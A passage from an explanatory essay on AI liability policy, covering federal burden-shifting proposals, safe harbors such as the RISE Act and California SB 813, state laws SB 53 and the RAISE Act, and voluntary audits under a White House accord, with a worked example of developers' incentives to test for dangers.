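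In September, senators were also discussing a rule that would put the burden on developers before anyone gets hurt, by letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer that had run no tests would have little evidence to submit, so the rule would create a strong incentive to test if officials could judge the quality of the evidence and penalize a poor answer. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, so claimants could lose state standards they might otherwise rely on. A House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, takes a similar approach with compulsory outside audits and civil penalties, according to a summary by Samp, Tobey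 and colleagues in *US Federal*.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that it may not be strong enough, and that few precedents show who pays when an agent causes harm. In the worked example, a developer with a 10% chance of losing under ordinary law had no reason to run the test. The administration's AI task force has also demanded that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", with unspecified consequences for delay. A company must notice an incident before it can disclose it, so the demand mainly puts pressure on companies that already monitor their models.

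### Safe harbors for disclosure or certification

A safe harbor protects a developer from some liability if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would create one for AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use. Developers would get immunity if they published information about how their models work and where they fail, but NBC News reports that the immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill, too, lapses when this Congress ends.

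Lummis argues that professionals should be responsible for their own advice and that her bill would require transparency while protecting innovation. The bill rewards developers for disclosing known failures but gives them much less reason to find new ones, because a developer that searches briefly can truthfully publish a short list of limitations. De Chiara and colleagues' analysis also implies that a developer that isn't liable when a doctor relies on a wrong answer has less reason to make the answers more accurate.

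As originally written, California's Senate Bill 813 would have protected AI developers from claims for injury or property damage if state-approved private organizations had certified their models. The legislature didn't pass the bill in 2025. Supporters thought it would produce expert standards that could change faster than statutes. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* objects that it would remove the main incentive to make a system safe before release and leave much to the certifiers.

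The worked example also suggests that a developer might seek certification only if the required test is weak. Suppose certification gives complete immunity but requires the proper $1m test and a $20m fix for any danger it finds. Certification would cost the developer an expected $2.6m. A developer that doesn't look expects to pay only $1.0m under ordinary law, so it would decline. If certifiers accepted the token test, the cost would fall to $0.2m, and the developer would take the immunity while society's expected cost stayed at $9.7m.

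The same safe harbor would work much better alongside a burden-shifting rule that raised claimants' chance of winning to 70%. Not looking would then cost the developer $7.0m, and it would choose the proper test at $2.6m. A safe harbor is therefore worth offering only to developers that already face a serious risk of losing a lawsuit, and only for testing that has a good chance of finding the danger. Victims of dangers that certified tests missed would still receive no compensation.

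### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law gives an injured person a new right to sue for a violation, though SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. The state collects the penalties, which are up to $1m per violation in California.

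Courts may still use these laws as standards of care. Under a burden-shifting rule in California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of injury. The defendant must then prove that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. A developer that skipped an assessment promised in its framework might face this presumption after a catastrophe.

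The man with the damaged liver probably couldn't use the presumption, because SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Even victims of a catastrophe would have to prove that the violation caused their injuries before the presumption helped them, and a missing test makes that hard.

Both laws also give developers some reason not to look for failures. California requires developers to report most incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline. Because SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer might also advise promising fewer tests. A stricter version would require a minimum amount of monitoring and count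 the deadline from when that monitoring should have revealed the incident.

### Voluntary audits under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed in September. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", Roll Call reports, and Senator Andy Kim replied at Hawley's hearing that the country couldn't rely on companies' voluntary commitments alone.

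The Accord creates no presumption or private claim, so missing the deadline wouldn't shift any burden in court. The auditors will also be in place before the rules they are supposed to apply, because minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027. How much the auditors look for will depend on those standards and on the access each company gives them.

The audits could still affect lawsuits. If six leading companies hire outside auditors, a claimant can argue that a reasonable frontier developer does so, and a seventh company without one will have to explain why. A company that advertises its audits and then ignores them may face a claim for misleading the public. The audit reports may also become evidence. If an auditor finds dangerous doses in 2% of answers, the company can't easily deny that it knew. Unless the law also puts companies at a disadvantage for not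 checking, the company has a reason to leave that question out of next year's audit.
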